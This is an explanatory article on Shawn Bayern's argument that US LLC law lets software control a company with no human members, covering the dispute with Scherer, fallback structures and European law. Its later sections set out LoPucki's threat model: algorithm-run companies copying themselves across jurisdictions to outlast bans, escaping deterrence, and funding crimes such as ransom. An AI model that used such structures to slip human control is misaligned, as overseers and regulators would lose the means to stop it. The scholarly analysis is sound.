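# Shawn Bayern's Autonomous Organizations and companies controlled by algorithms

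## How Bayern arrived at the company without members, 2014 to 2016

Shawn Bayern uses the term "autonomous organization" for a legal entity whose internal decisions come from software or some other non-human system. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University and a former software developer, has argued since 2014 that American company law already allows such entities, without new legislation. The entity is usually a limited liability company (LLC), a common US business form, from which the last human owner has withdrawn.

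*Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern's book-length statement of the argument, opens by asking whether a robot can buy a house. Bayern guesses that a hundred lawyers would probably all say no, and concedes that they would be formally right. A robot cannot hold title to a house or enter a contract of sale on its own, because American law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. But a company can do both, and if its rules commit it to act as the robot's software determines, the software in practice buys the house, with the company's name on the deed.

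### Persons, companies and agreements

Bayern uses "legal personhood" in the narrow sense it has in private law, which covers contract, property and tort (the law of civil wrongs). In this sense, a legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue, be sued, employ others or act for them. Bayern takes a stricter definition from Wesley Hohfeld, who classified the basic legal relations in 1917. Under that definition, a legal person is anything to which the law can ascribe a right, a duty or a power. Different legal persons can have different rights, duties and powers. Bayern (2021) points out in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of 'Autonomous Organizations'* that corporations cannot marry and that two humans cannot merge. Bayern's argument does not involve constitutional rights such as free speech, which dominate American debates over corporate personhood.

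An LLC is a legal person of this everyday kind. Its owners, called members, do not owe its debts merely because they own it. They run it under an operating agreement, a private contract that sets out who decides what and how the agreement can be changed. State statutes supply other rules, most of which are defaults that apply only where the agreement does not cover a matter, though a few are mandatory and override the agreement.

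Dissolution starts the process of closing an LLC. The company still exists, but it must wind up its affairs, pay its creditors and distribute whatever remains. It ceases to exist at termination. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), which lawyers call RULLCA, is a model statute from 2006 with amendments from 2013. It lets a company rescind its dissolution, but only before termination. It also makes winding up after dissolution mandatory, so an operating agreement cannot let a dissolved company carry on regardless. A founder who wants a company to last without members therefore has to prevent dissolution altogether.

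This freedom of design is fairly new. *Business Law Beyond Business* (Bayern, 2021) describes how rigid corporations still were in the middle of the twentieth century. Statutes required annual shareholder meetings and a board of at least three directors, and anyone with a list of the shareholders and directors knew nearly everything about how the company was governed. Partnerships ran on private agreement, but the common law treated them only as relationships between people, not as legal entities. Over the following decades, partnerships became entities and corporations became more flexible in structure. The LLC, which dates from 1977 and was widely used by the 1990s, was a legal entity with a flexible structure from the start. Corporation law remains less flexible. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) notes that the model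 corporation statute lets shareholders abolish the board by agreement but has no matching provision for abolishing the shareholders.

### Software with money of its own

In the 2021 interview, Bayern traced the idea first to a colleague who didn't know their own salary. The colleague was due a raise that a bulk computer process would apply, so possibly no human knew the new salary, yet the raise was binding. Bayern had also followed a debate between two partnership scholars, Robert Hillman and Donald Weidner, over whether a partnership can continue with only one partner. Bayern wondered why a business that can do without co-owners needs even one owner.

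Cryptocurrency gave these thoughts a practical use. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014), which the Northwestern University Law Review published online that April, begins by observing that software already moved large sums of money. Trading programs bought and sold on financial markets with little supervision, but they used accounts in the names of people and companies, and nobody thought of the programs as owning anything. Software could not hold its own bank account because banks have to verify their customers. Bitcoin requires no such verification. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, designed a network in which users' computers agree on a single ledger of payments, so that nobody can spend the same coin twice and no bank has to keep the books. Any person or program that has the private key to some bitcoins can spend them.

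Bayern's opening example is a program that one might call a computer virus if it did not do something useful, such as storing backup copies of customers' data. Following its own code, it takes payment in bitcoins and uses them to rent disk space and processing power. Similarly, the software that operates a network of vending machines could offer bitcoins to anyone willing to install or refill a machine, and pay them after verifying the work. Such a business need not make a profit for anyone, so it might charge less than its competitors. Bayern suggests that programmers might build it because they enjoy the challenge, and that customers might contribute the starting funds because they expect a better deal.

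Bayern credits the idea of an ownerless business to Meir Dan-Cohen. In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares until it owns itself, and compared the modern corporation to "a machine endowed with artificial intelligence". Bayern also acknowledges that software could hold wealth without Bitcoin, since a bank could identify account holders by passcode alone if the law allowed it. Bitcoin added a convenient and legal way to do what had until then been mostly a thought experiment.

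Controlling a key is not legal ownership, however, and a program that has only a key creates difficulties for the people it harms. It might break a supply contract, or the software behind a fleet of delivery drones might crash one into somebody's car. Bayern thought that courts might hold the designer liable for negligence, or even let the victim sue the system itself and enforce the judgment by seizing its keys, but called the proper response murky. Putting the software in an LLC makes this simpler, because the injured party can sue the company, and the company can hire a lawyer just as it hires someone to fill the machines. Bayern doubted that the artificial intelligence of 2014 could work out how to respond to a lawsuit, and suggested that the state grant the company legal recognition in exchange for a yearly fee and a digital channel kept open for court papers. The company would also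 have to satisfy judgments against it to stay in business. States already treat ordinary LLCs in nearly this way.

An LLC protects members from the company's liabilities, but it does not excuse anyone from liability for their own wrongs, so a careless designer probably stays liable with or without a company. Bayern accepts that a selfish developer may therefore see little reason to form one, which is a weakness in the scheme. The proposed solution was for future statutes to treat harm by an electronic agent as the company's liability and not the designer's. This would reward people for using the form but, unlike the rest of the scheme, would require new law.

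### The four steps

The 2014 essay established the possibility of an LLC with no members. The recipe for making one comes from the articles of 2015 and 2016, and Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, restates it in four steps:

1. A founder files the papers to create an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as an autonomous system determines, on whatever terms the founder chooses to write in.
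3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that the system runs on and any intellectual property that covers it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

Nobody disputes that one person can form an LLC or that an LLC can own machines and code. Bayern considers one possible objection to the operating agreement, drawn from Lauren Scholz's work on algorithmic contracts, that a promise to do whatever some software decides may be too indefinite to enforce. He replies that modern contract law enforces far vaguer agreements, and that the founder can in any case make the operating agreement as definite as necessary.

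The main dispute is over the founder's departure. The scheme depends on this step more than any other, because members can amend an operating agreement, and a founder who stayed could change the rules that put the software in control. After the last member leaves, no owner remains who could do so. Critics, who developed their case from 2017 onward, argue that courts would not let the company continue without members. Bayern has a fallback in which two LLCs become each other's only member.

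Under RULLCA, a member has the power to withdraw at any time, and withdrawal ends the member's say in management. But former members still owe any debts to the company that they incurred as members, and they keep any right they had to its distributions. They hold that right as transferees, the act's term for people with a claim on distributions but no vote. A founder who wants to leave the assets entirely to the software must therefore dispose of that right too.

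### The 90 days and the 180 days

Companies can lose all their members for ordinary reasons. Bayern's example is an LLC that holds a family's assets. When one parent dies, the other becomes the sole member. When that parent dies, the children can choose whether to become members, and the company may have no members for up to thirty days while they decide. The statutes have to provide for such gaps, and Bayern's argument depends on how they do so.

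*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, extends the idea to German, Swiss and British law and cites New York's provision with the date 1999. The provision lets an LLC go without members for 180 days after the last one leaves, or for "such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Bayern quoted the same wording again in 2019. It suits the argument well because it expressly lets the agreement change the length of the period. It is less clear that this power covers a company that will never have members again, because a period normally has an end. If an agreement set a period of a thousand years, a court might have to decide whether the provision allows it.

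The 2006 text of RULLCA has no such phrase. Section 701(a)(3) provides that an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule because it is not on the act's list, then in section 110(c), of matters that an operating agreement may not alter. The list does mention dissolution by court order, for instance on grounds of fraud or oppression, so he argues that the drafters had the causes of dissolution in mind when they wrote it. On this reading, an operating agreement could lengthen the 90 days or remove the limit. In 2014 Bayern acknowledged that the omission was "perhaps" an oversight.

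If so, the 2013 amendments left it in place. They moved the list to section 105(c), where it protects the causes of dissolution in section 701(a)(4) and again leaves out section 701(a)(3). In the accompanying comments, the Uniform Law Commission describes the act as mostly default rules and the list as its few mandatory ones, as Bayern's argument requires. But the commissioners approved the amendments in July 2013, nine months before the essay appeared, so their silence does not show whether they agreed with it. One of their comments, which weighs against his argument, states that no partnership can continue perpetually with a single partner. It cites as authority clauses in the partnership acts that dissolve a firm after 90 days with only one partner. Partnership acts have their own lists of mandatory rules, so the comment does not settle the matter for LLCs, but it does suggest that the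 drafters thought of 90-day clauses as real limits.

According to Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, more than twenty states had based their LLC laws on RULLCA by 2019. More recent state texts keep the 90 days but add an exception. Under the Florida Statutes' *Events causing dissolution* (2023) and the Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2024, renumbered in October 2026), the company does not dissolve if transferees with a majority of the rights to distributions agree to admit a new member and that person joins. A founder who withdrew but kept those rights could use this exception to bring the company back under human ownership. Bayern's reading of the 90 days as a default rule still holds, but the exception also shows that the period is meant for finding a new member.

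As of 2019, Delaware's LLC Act declared a general policy of giving "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" in LLC agreements. A Delaware court that took this policy seriously would hesitate to rewrite a founder's agreement, but the policy does not itself affect how long a company may go without members.

Bayern's argument needs only one permissive state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts across the United States judge a company's internal governance by the law of the state where its founders formed it. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that only one state should have authority over a corporation's internal affairs. A founder can therefore form the LLC in the most permissive state and expect other states to accept the result. The founder has to choose the state when filing, because under RULLCA an operating agreement cannot replace one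 state's governing law with another's. A company that does business in other states would ordinarily register there too, but Bayern notes that registration does not change the rules on membership.

According to the commissioners' comments, internal affairs include the meaning and enforcement of the operating agreement, but not whether a particular person had the power to bind the company. The law of the place where the dealing happened can govern that question. This limit matters for a robot trying to buy a house, because other states might accept that a company without members exists and still apply their own rules on whether a given signature committed it to the purchase.

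### Agreements as algorithms

Why software should be able to direct a company at all is a separate question from the missing members, and Bayern addressed it in the article on business-entity law. The article first appeared in the Stanford Technology Law Review in 2015 and then in the European Journal of Risk Regulation in 2016. Bayern argues there that agreements are "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that the two have the same structure. An enforceable agreement can attach legal consequences to any state of a process that people can discern. Bayern and five co-authors later named this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle.

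The book illustrates it with a contract for sporks. A seller promises to deliver 500,000 of them, provided that the seller has access to that many on July 2. Lawyers call the proviso a condition: the duty to deliver arises only if the condition holds. A programmer would recognize an if-statement, an instruction that a computer carries out only when some test comes out true, and Bayern writes the contract out as one:

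`if (adequateSupply()) sellerObligation = true;`

Here `adequateSupply` stands for a function that determines whether the seller has enough stock. Nothing in contract law limits how complicated the test may be. It could be a program on one known computer, a program spread over thousands, or whatever software a robot is running. Bayern knows of no doctrine that stops an obligation from arising merely because a court would have to work hard to determine what it is. An operating agreement is also an agreement, so it can contain a condition of the same form that governs the company's conduct instead of the sale of sporks. For example, it can say that if the system outputs an order to buy, the company buys.

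The one requirement is that the state of the system be verifiable, a term Bayern takes from the economics of contracts. It means, roughly, that someone could prove to a court what the system's output was. The word "isomorphic" may be stronger than the argument requires. Contracts are full of words like "reasonable", which courts apply by judgment, and it is far from obvious that every such contract has an equivalent program. Bayern's scheme relies only on an agreement's ability to adopt whatever a program can output.

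The system therefore does not have to be intelligent, and on this point Bayern differs from earlier writers. Lawrence Solum, who asked in 1992 whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee, thought the first inquiry should be whether it was competent to administer the trust. Bayern's technique requires no such inquiry. It works regardless of the software's "intelligence", and the law can give effect to what the software does without anyone first settling what consciousness is or how clever a machine must be to deserve rights. Bayern remarks that a dog could control a legal entity, so long as the operating agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger.

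The drawback is that nothing in the scheme screens out bad software. A court will enter a default judgment against a company that fails to answer a claim, and a simple program may be unable to detect one. Bayern's remedy is that, before leaving, the founder can put a human lawyer on retainer whose only power is to respond to lawsuits.

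## The dispute over whether the statutes allow it, 2017 to 2019

The most detailed objection to the memberless company came from Matthew Scherer, who had already written about regulating AI. In May and June 2017, Scherer published three posts on the blog Law and AI, including one on New York's LLC statute and another on RULLCA. *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer 2018), published in the Nevada Law Journal, then developed Scherer's objection to the founder's withdrawal.

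Bayern replied on June 24, 2019, in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, which deals only with what the statutes permit. He accepts that legislatures could repeal them. Neither writer could cite a ruling on a company controlled by an algorithm, and no later one is known. They were therefore arguing about how a court would read the statutes in a future case.

### Definitions and operative rules

New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", which seems to exclude a company without members. Scherer concludes, in a line Bayern quotes, that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". Robert Hillman had made the same kind of argument about partnerships in the debate that helped give Bayern the idea. The uniform partnership act defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, so Hillman argued that a firm with one partner left had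 to dissolve. Donald Weidner, who had been the act's reporter (its lead drafter), answered that Hillman was treating a definition as an extra dissolution rule, when the act already had three articles on how partnerships break up.

Bayern's answer to Scherer is much the same, and it is stronger than Scherer's argument. A definition explains a word, and the operative sections determine what happens to a company. Since 1953 the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters, "Do not include substantive provisions in a definition." New York's definition also applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same statute describes circumstances in which a company without members does not dissolve. If the definition worked as Scherer suggests, a company would cease to exist when its sole owner died, before the heirs could act.

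Scherer also relies on how the statutes describe management. New York's statute vests management in the members, and RULLCA divides companies into member-managed and manager-managed ones. Scherer infers that courts would not recognize a company with nobody in either role. But RULLCA defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed. The two categories therefore cover every LLC, and a company with no members and no managers counts, oddly, as member-managed. The definition does not specify who acts for a company that has no members to make decisions, and Bayern relies entirely on the operating agreement for that.

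In the posts, Scherer had gone further and argued that company managers in New York must be human, because the statute refers to a manager as "him or her". But companies have managed other companies for decades, including in New York, and legislators often use such pronouns loosely. Bayern cites an Illinois law that allows for a corporate applicant but then refers to "his or her principal". In the later article, Scherer called the pronouns a "legislative Freudian slip", a sign that the legislature meant humans to have ultimate control. That is probably a fair guess at what the legislators had in mind, but the pronouns are weak evidence of a legal requirement.

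### Whether a temporary gap can become permanent

Bayern also argues that memberless companies are nothing new. Virginia's statute allows an LLC to have no members when it is formed and, according to Bayern, sets no default deadline for finding a replacement when the last member leaves. North Carolina removed its requirement that a new LLC have an initial member. The 2006 text of RULLCA requires organizers to state on the certificate whether the company will have no members at filing. Lawyers call these shelf LLCs because they are prepared in advance and kept until a client needs one. Carter Bishop, one of RULLCA's two reporters, recalled "considerable debate" over the provision, so the drafters had considered companies without members.

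Bayern concedes, though, that a shelf company, which is waiting for an owner, differs from a company that software runs. Under the 2006 text of RULLCA, the certificate lapses unless an organizer reports within 90 days that the company has a member. Nevada's statute, as given in FindLaw's *Filing requirements* as of January 2025, requires a company to have one or more members "at all times after commencement of business" and provides that filing the articles does not count as commencing business. A Nevada company can therefore exist without members before it starts business, but ordinarily cannot do business without them. Because this is an operative rule, Bayern's point about definitions does not overcome it.

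Nevada does make an exception, in its section on dissolution, with wording similar to New York's. Under Public.Law's *NRS 86.491*, a company that has lost all its members must dissolve within 180 days, "or such other period" as its articles or operating agreement provide. The company avoids dissolution if certain events occur within that period, and the first one listed involves the personal representative, who administers a dead member's estate. This suggests that the period is meant for arranging a succession, which weakens the position of a founder who sets a very long one.

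In a short version of the argument, published that November by Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern called New York's clause "perhaps" the more evocative one. RULLCA's may be more useful, because Bayern reads it as letting a founder delete the limit instead of stretching it. Scherer denied this, because nothing in RULLCA expressly authorizes the operating agreement to govern when a company must dissolve. But RULLCA doesn't require express authorization, since the agreement prevails unless the act's list of mandatory rules forbids it. In a 2013 comment that Bayern quotes, the Uniform Law Commission also describes the whole dissolution section as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators.

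The comment is the best textual evidence for Bayern's position, and more direct than the missing entry on the list. But it is a general remark about a section, and a judge could accept it and still doubt that it covers a company meant never to have a member again. Bayern and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2017, when they wrote that relying on rules made for the end of a company's life would preserve indefinitely "a state of affairs that was intended to be temporary".

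If a court held the 90 days binding, the company would dissolve. Scherer quotes a 1934 New York appellate decision to argue that dissolution means a corporation's "utter extinction". Bayern points out that the state's highest court reversed that decision the following year and held that the company could still defend its right to exist. Under the current model corporation statute, a dissolved corporation can sue and be sued in its own name, and under RULLCA a dissolved LLC can do so while it winds up. Non-members can carry out the winding up, which may take years, and Bayern thinks an algorithm could direct them. However, a storage service that kept signing up new customers for years would have trouble showing that it was winding up.

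### The robot's house

Scherer's broadest argument is that courts would reject an absurd result even if the words of a statute allowed it. On this view, law exists to order human activities. Bayern says he would happily abandon a literal reading that led to bad results, but he complains that Scherer never explains why this result would be intolerable. Lawyers already accept companies without members for limited purposes, and they accept that a payroll program can bind an employer to a pay rise. Bayern's proposal combines the two.

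Bayern also appeals to the history of single-owner corporations. In 1938 Warner Fuller observed that hardly any general incorporation statute expressly authorized them, and that most did not even seem to contemplate them. Courts still generally accepted them. This precedent helps Bayern more against the charge of novelty than against the charge of absurdity, because a one-person company still has a person who benefits from it and can change its course. Bayern responds that a company can serve people without having them as members. He imagines one that uses software to award grants to anyone who produces a formally verifiable mathematical proof.

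The absurdity argument is hardest to defend in the example of the house. Suppose a founder has withdrawn from an LLC without telling anyone, and a robot's software causes the company to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbors discover what controls its owner. The seller or the neighbors go to court. Bayern asks what wrong either has suffered. The seller agreed to a price and received it. If a court reversed the sale, the seller would return $350,000 and get back a house worth $390,000. The neighbors have lost nothing, and Bayern cannot identify a claim they could bring. RULLCA lets a member ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, but this company has no members.

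Bayern also asks what a court could order if it found the company dissolved. The seller might get the house back and keep the money, or the state might seize the house and auction it. He thinks judges would be reluctant to order either, especially if the company were an online service that had completed millions of transactions. But dissolution requires neither. The company could sell the house at the current price as part of winding up, and the original purchase would stand. A court that disliked the arrangement could therefore close the company without undoing its past transactions. It would then have to decide who gets the surplus, because a founder who gave up all rights to distributions has left nobody with an obvious claim to it.

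People who do business with the company are more likely than the neighbors to raise the question. A seller might have second thoughts before the sale was complete, a bank might hesitate to lend against the house, or a later buyer's lawyer might ask who had authority to sign the deed. Any of them could refuse to deal with the company without asking a court to dissolve it, and the company would then have to sue to establish that it could bind itself.

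### Two companies that own each other

One of Bayern's fallbacks, cross-ownership, would work even if a court held that every LLC needs a member. A founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that hands decisions to software. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder leaves both. Each company is then the other's only member.

Corporation law has long restricted this kind of circular ownership, because managers could use it to entrench themselves. In Delaware, if a corporation controls a second company that owns some of its shares, the second company can't vote those shares. Bayern notes that a typical LLC statute has no such rule, and that his scheme would work even if it did, because the software can stay in charge without either company voting.

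Cross-ownership gives each company a sole member again, and by default that member can rewrite the company's operating agreement. Whatever controls A could therefore act as B's member and change the rules that govern B. Unless the agreements prevent this, the software gains a power to change its own terms that it would not have in a memberless company. Also, if A closes, B loses its only member, and the dispute over the 90 days arises again.

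Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, found this version more convincing than the original. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) credits Bayern with showing that anyone can confer legal personhood on an algorithm by putting it in control of an LLC. He doubted that an LLC could last without members, but cross-ownership persuaded him that algorithms could lawfully control a company. He considered that a grave danger, so he had no reason to exaggerate the scheme's legal soundness.

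LoPucki extended the argument to corporations. Delaware's statute normally puts a corporation under a board of directors, who must be human, but allows the certificate of incorporation to provide otherwise. In 2016 LoPucki tested this exception with a corporation whose certificate put an LLC in charge instead of a board, and Delaware accepted the filing. Software that controls the LLC would also control the corporation.

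The test shows that a founder can register such a corporation with the state, but not that a court would uphold the clause, because a filing office receives documents and does not rule on disputes about them. One of the main complaints in LoPucki's article is that American states cannot tell who controls the entities they charter, so accepting the filing does not mean the state approved of control by software. The test also concerned management, not ownership, so it leaves open who the members of the managing LLC must be.

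### A thousand members who cannot agree

Bayern's other fallback keeps human members but leaves them practically unable to interfere. He borrows the term "vetogate" from political science, where it means a point at which somebody can block a bill, and applies it to operating agreements. Ordinary companies also have vetogates, such as a supermajority requirement for essential decisions.

Bayern takes this to an extreme with an LLC of 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and scattered widely, who each receive a small sum for joining. Software runs the company. At least 990 members must approve any new business decision or change to the operating agreement. Twenty members accept a further payment in return for a promise to vote no on everything, which leaves at most 980 votes in favor, ten short of the threshold. To change anything, at least ten of the twenty would have to break their promise,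 and if only ten did, all the other 980 members would have to turn up and agree.

Nobody would need to go this far, because four people who all want to keep the software in control could remain as members and require unanimity for any interference. Even a single member can be prevented from interfering, since RULLCA lets an operating agreement require an outsider's approval, or some other condition, before it can be amended. Without such a clause, a founder who stayed on alone could take the company's gains.

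Members who cannot act might ask a court to dissolve the company for deadlock. Courts rarely grant such requests, and a New York appellate court held in 2010 that the test is whether the company can still operate under its agreement and achieve its purpose. A company that software is running smoothly would seem to pass. But an operating agreement cannot rule out court-ordered dissolution, so the scheme with 1,000 members creates 1,000 people who might apply for it, while the memberless company has no members who could.

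Bayern reads one of Scherer's 2017 posts as conceding that a founder could get this far in practice, because Scherer wrote that he saw no provisions that "would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup". Bayern also thinks that a ban on software-controlled companies would be hard to enforce.

### Germany, Switzerland and Britain

European company law leaves less to private agreement. In 2017, Bayern and colleagues looked for equivalents in three countries, and the most common obstacle was a rule that a human being must head the company.

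German lawyers have argued about memberless companies for over a century. The German limited company, the GmbH, can lose its last member if it acquires all its own shares or inherits them from its sole owner. Max Hachenburg argued in 1915 that such a company could continue indefinitely. Other writers regard any act that would leave a company without members as void. The prevailing opinion is that a memberless company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves, although scholars disagree about whether dissolution starts automatically. A central objection is that a company without members has no body able to make decisions, and the co-authors suggest that software could serve as that body. But German law allows only natural persons to be directors of a GmbH. The Constitutional Court upheld a similar restriction in another field in 2016, so a challenge to this one might not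 succeed.

Daniel Häusermann, one of the co-authors, had already answered Bayern under Swiss law in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, which developed the ideas that the joint article summarizes. A Swiss stock corporation or limited company needs at least one owner and at least one human director or managing officer. Two companies cannot avoid the need for an outside owner by owning each other, because a subsidiary may not own all of its parent. Software can still run the business, but directors who leave everything to it may be liable for its decisions as if they had made them.

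The Swiss foundation looks more promising, because it is a fund dedicated to a purpose and never has members. But it needs human trustees, normally at least three, and a public authority supervises it permanently. It must also benefit someone, so a foundation that ran an archive for the public would probably qualify, but one that kept software running for the software's own sake might not.

In Britain every company must have at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) has no board. It needs two members, and both can be companies. The members could agree to let software determine the LLP's actions, and then take no part in its daily business. If they are British companies, each must still have a human director.

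The co-authors also consider what would happen if both members left at once. The statute makes a member personally liable for carrying on business for more than six months with fewer than two members, but no member would be left to hold liable, and nothing in the statute closes the LLP automatically. A creditor could still ask a court to wind it up. Nobody could sign its accounts, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file them. The co-authors knew of no litigation over either arrangement, and they thought the one that keeps two members was more likely to succeed.

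## The 2021 book: uses, dangers and limits

In his articles, Bayern argued that software can already run a company that has no owners. In the book, he repeats that argument, adds that such companies are desirable, and describes the problems they would cause in other areas of law. The fifth chapter, *The Advantages of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), defends them on policy grounds and rejects several objections that Bayern considers plausible but misguided. The sixth chapter covers their limits.

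There is no known independent review of the book. The publisher prints two endorsements, one from Thomas Burri, who co-wrote the 2017 article on European law, and one from Woodrow Barfield, who edited handbooks containing earlier versions of some of the material. Bayern thanks both in the acknowledgments. The fullest challenge to the book's optimism is still LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities*, which appeared three years earlier.

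### Promises that founders cannot take back

An owner can let software run a business without giving up the company. According to Bayern, a founder may still want to give it up in order to make a legally enforceable commitment not to interfere.

One example is an algorithmic charity. A rich donor wants to fund grant proposals with certain verifiable features far into the future. The usual method is a foundation with a staff, but the donor may worry that future employees will be corrupt or incompetent. A company whose software checks the proposals and pays the grants avoids that risk. Bayern admits that somebody might hack the software, so the donor has to decide which risk is worse. Bayern sees the scheme as an extension of the ordinary trust, which is already an algorithm that its drafter hopes people will carry out. Even LoPucki thought that such philanthropic entities might be more trustworthy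 than charities and foundations, which often fail to follow their donors' instructions.

Another example is a book publisher that sets up an independent broker to license the reuse of its books. The publisher wants to assure its authors that an algorithm, not the publisher, will decide who gets a license. That assurance is worth little if the publisher can overrule the algorithm, as it could if the broker remained an ordinary subsidiary. The publisher would therefore have to give up its membership in the broker or accept limits on its power to amend the broker's operating agreement.

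Code alone may not secure the commitment either. Bayern cites the DAO, an investment fund run by software on the Ethereum blockchain. After funds were stolen from it in a hack, a fairly small group altered the blockchain to reverse the theft. Founders may therefore need the law to stop people from changing a program meant to be unchangeable.

Bayern has since become more doubtful about the savings from such arrangements. *Trusting organizational law* (Bayern, 2025) argues that in developed legal systems, governance by algorithm will probably cost more than choosing and trusting an existing third party. The article is about blockchains and similar technologies as substitutes for company law, whereas the book connects software to company law. But the comparison also applies to the publisher, which could hire a reputable licensing agency. The book's case is more persuasive for a donor who expects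 to outlive every person worth trusting, or whose charity has too many small decisions for a staff to make.

### Why software makes an awkward agent

Agency law is an older way for one party's acts to create obligations for another. An agent acts for a principal and under the principal's control, so an employee who signs a supply contract can bind the employer. If software could be an agent, it could make contracts for its user without a special company.

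Bayern prefers agreements, which the chapter *The Legal Role of Algorithms* (2021) presents as the most convenient way for existing private law to recognize algorithms. Bayern considers agency law unsuitable, citing ambiguities in applying it to algorithms, uncertainty about who their principals are, and the complexity of liability.

Under the ordinary rules of agency, an agent has to consent to the role, and its authority depends partly on what it reasonably believes the principal wants, but a program may have no beliefs for a court to assess. A delivery drone might also have several possible principals, including the shop that uses it, the firm that leases it out and the developer who updates its software. The law on employers' liability assumes that someone injured by a worker could also sue that worker, but a drone has no money of its own to pay damages.

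An operating agreement avoids much of this, because an injured person can sue the company. Agency law still matters when an outsider needs to know whether a signature binds the company.

### What LoPucki feared

LoPucki starts with what an algorithm could do without a company. It could encrypt people's data, demand a ransom and collect the money in bitcoin. But it would need an identity to use the proceeds to lease an office, open a bank account, sue a supplier or order goods from Amazon. It could pose as a human, but someone might discover the fraud, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person.

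A company solves the problem lawfully. Business people are used to dealing with companies and aren't surprised when one sends a different representative to each meeting. An algorithm that controlled a company could trade, accumulate wealth and spend it in the legitimate economy.

A company with a human in charge would provide the same identity, but LoPucki thinks the human makes it safer. Software lacks sympathy unless somebody programs it in, so it might pursue a goal well past the point where almost any person would stop. It is also harder to deter, because a government can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and relatives can pressure them, but with an algorithm in control, only the company's resources are at risk.

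Algorithms are also easy to copy. LoPucki reported in 2018 that forming a company could cost as little as $70 and, in some places, take only an hour. If copies of the software controlled companies in three jurisdictions, a court order against one company would not affect the other two. He imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities, and concludes that if an entity had a copy in each, an average of one copy would survive. The chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, if the ten decisions were independent, and lower if one jurisdiction's ban encouraged others.

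In the article on business-entity law, Bayern wrote that legislatures could "easily amend the LLC acts" if they disliked the result. LoPucki replies that such amendments are impossible in practice because governments compete to sell company charters. The internal affairs doctrine lets founders choose the company law they prefer, wherever they plan to do business. In 2005, more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from selling and maintaining charters. A state that banned algorithmic control would lose business, because founders would get their charters elsewhere and existing companies could move.

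LoPucki thinks prevention would require direct regulation of how developers program advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, disclosure of every company's real owners, and automatic tracing of money across borders. He doubts that governments could do all this in time. By 2021 Bayern no longer described prevention as easy. He said in the interview about the book that these companies would be very hard to prevent because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to set one up. The two largely agree that a ban would be difficult, but only LoPucki finds this alarming.

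### How far Bayern's replies go

LoPucki quotes Bayern's main reply, which predates the warning. Bayern wrote that software can already do most of these things with "a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person". The owner of an ordinary company can let a program make every decision, and outsiders may see no difference. This answers the concern about identity well, because abolishing companies without members would not stop anyone from giving an AI agent a company's name and bank account.

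This answer is weaker on deterrence, because an owner who lets a program decide can also switch it off, and can go to prison for failing to do so. The collaborator may also be needed only once. Bayern compared legal personhood to fire because anyone who has it can give it to others. A company controlled by a program could therefore form more companies without human help.

Both writers underestimated how soon software would be able to use these powers. LoPucki expected a complex business to need something like IBM's Watson, which had cost an estimated $900 million to $1.8 billion to develop. In the book's preface, Bayern doubted that human-like AI was close, and he recalled challenging a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who predicted "mind uploading" within a decade.

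AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* cites a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the length of the software engineering tasks the models could complete had been doubling every seven months, though this does not establish that a model could run a company for years. If a program needs regular repairs, a human has to stay involved, and a government can threaten that person. LoPucki's argument about the missing human therefore becomes stronger as programs need less help.

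His claim about ruthlessness needs more qualification. Developers now train their models to refuse many harmful requests, so indifference to human suffering is not simply the default. A malicious founder can still choose a model with weak safeguards, or remove the safeguards from one whose weights are public.

Bayern also replies that the company is still subject to the same outside law as any other. In *Business Law Beyond Business*, Bayern argues that ordinary regulation can deal with ordinary harms, while company law should cover only how companies are governed. This answers part of the argument about charter competition, because choosing Nevada's company law does not let a founder choose the criminal, tax or tort law that applies where the company operates. But it does not help regulators find out that software controls a company, which was another of LoPucki's concerns.

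Outside law can also deter some conduct. LoPucki says that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them", but the law is often concerned with the means. A storage company that would lose its servers for cheating customers has a reason to treat them honestly, if its software takes the loss into account. The people who work for it or handle its money can still go to prison. Such threats do little to deter a company with a destructive goal and few assets.

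Copying is the hardest problem for Bayern's position, because a judgment against one company does not automatically bind another that runs the same software. However, copying the code does not copy money or houses, so each new company needs its own funds, and creditors can sometimes recover assets that a debtor has moved out of reach. These constraints limit the copies' ability to build businesses more than their ability to do online damage that takes little money.

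Bayern also jokes that a malicious AI is unlikely to take over the world by buying houses, and adds that he can think of worse things than automating landlords away. But LoPucki's examples include ransom, money laundering and a brokerage that matches assassins with customers. In these crimes, the power to hire and pay people matters much more than the power to own a house.

### Dignity and control by the dead

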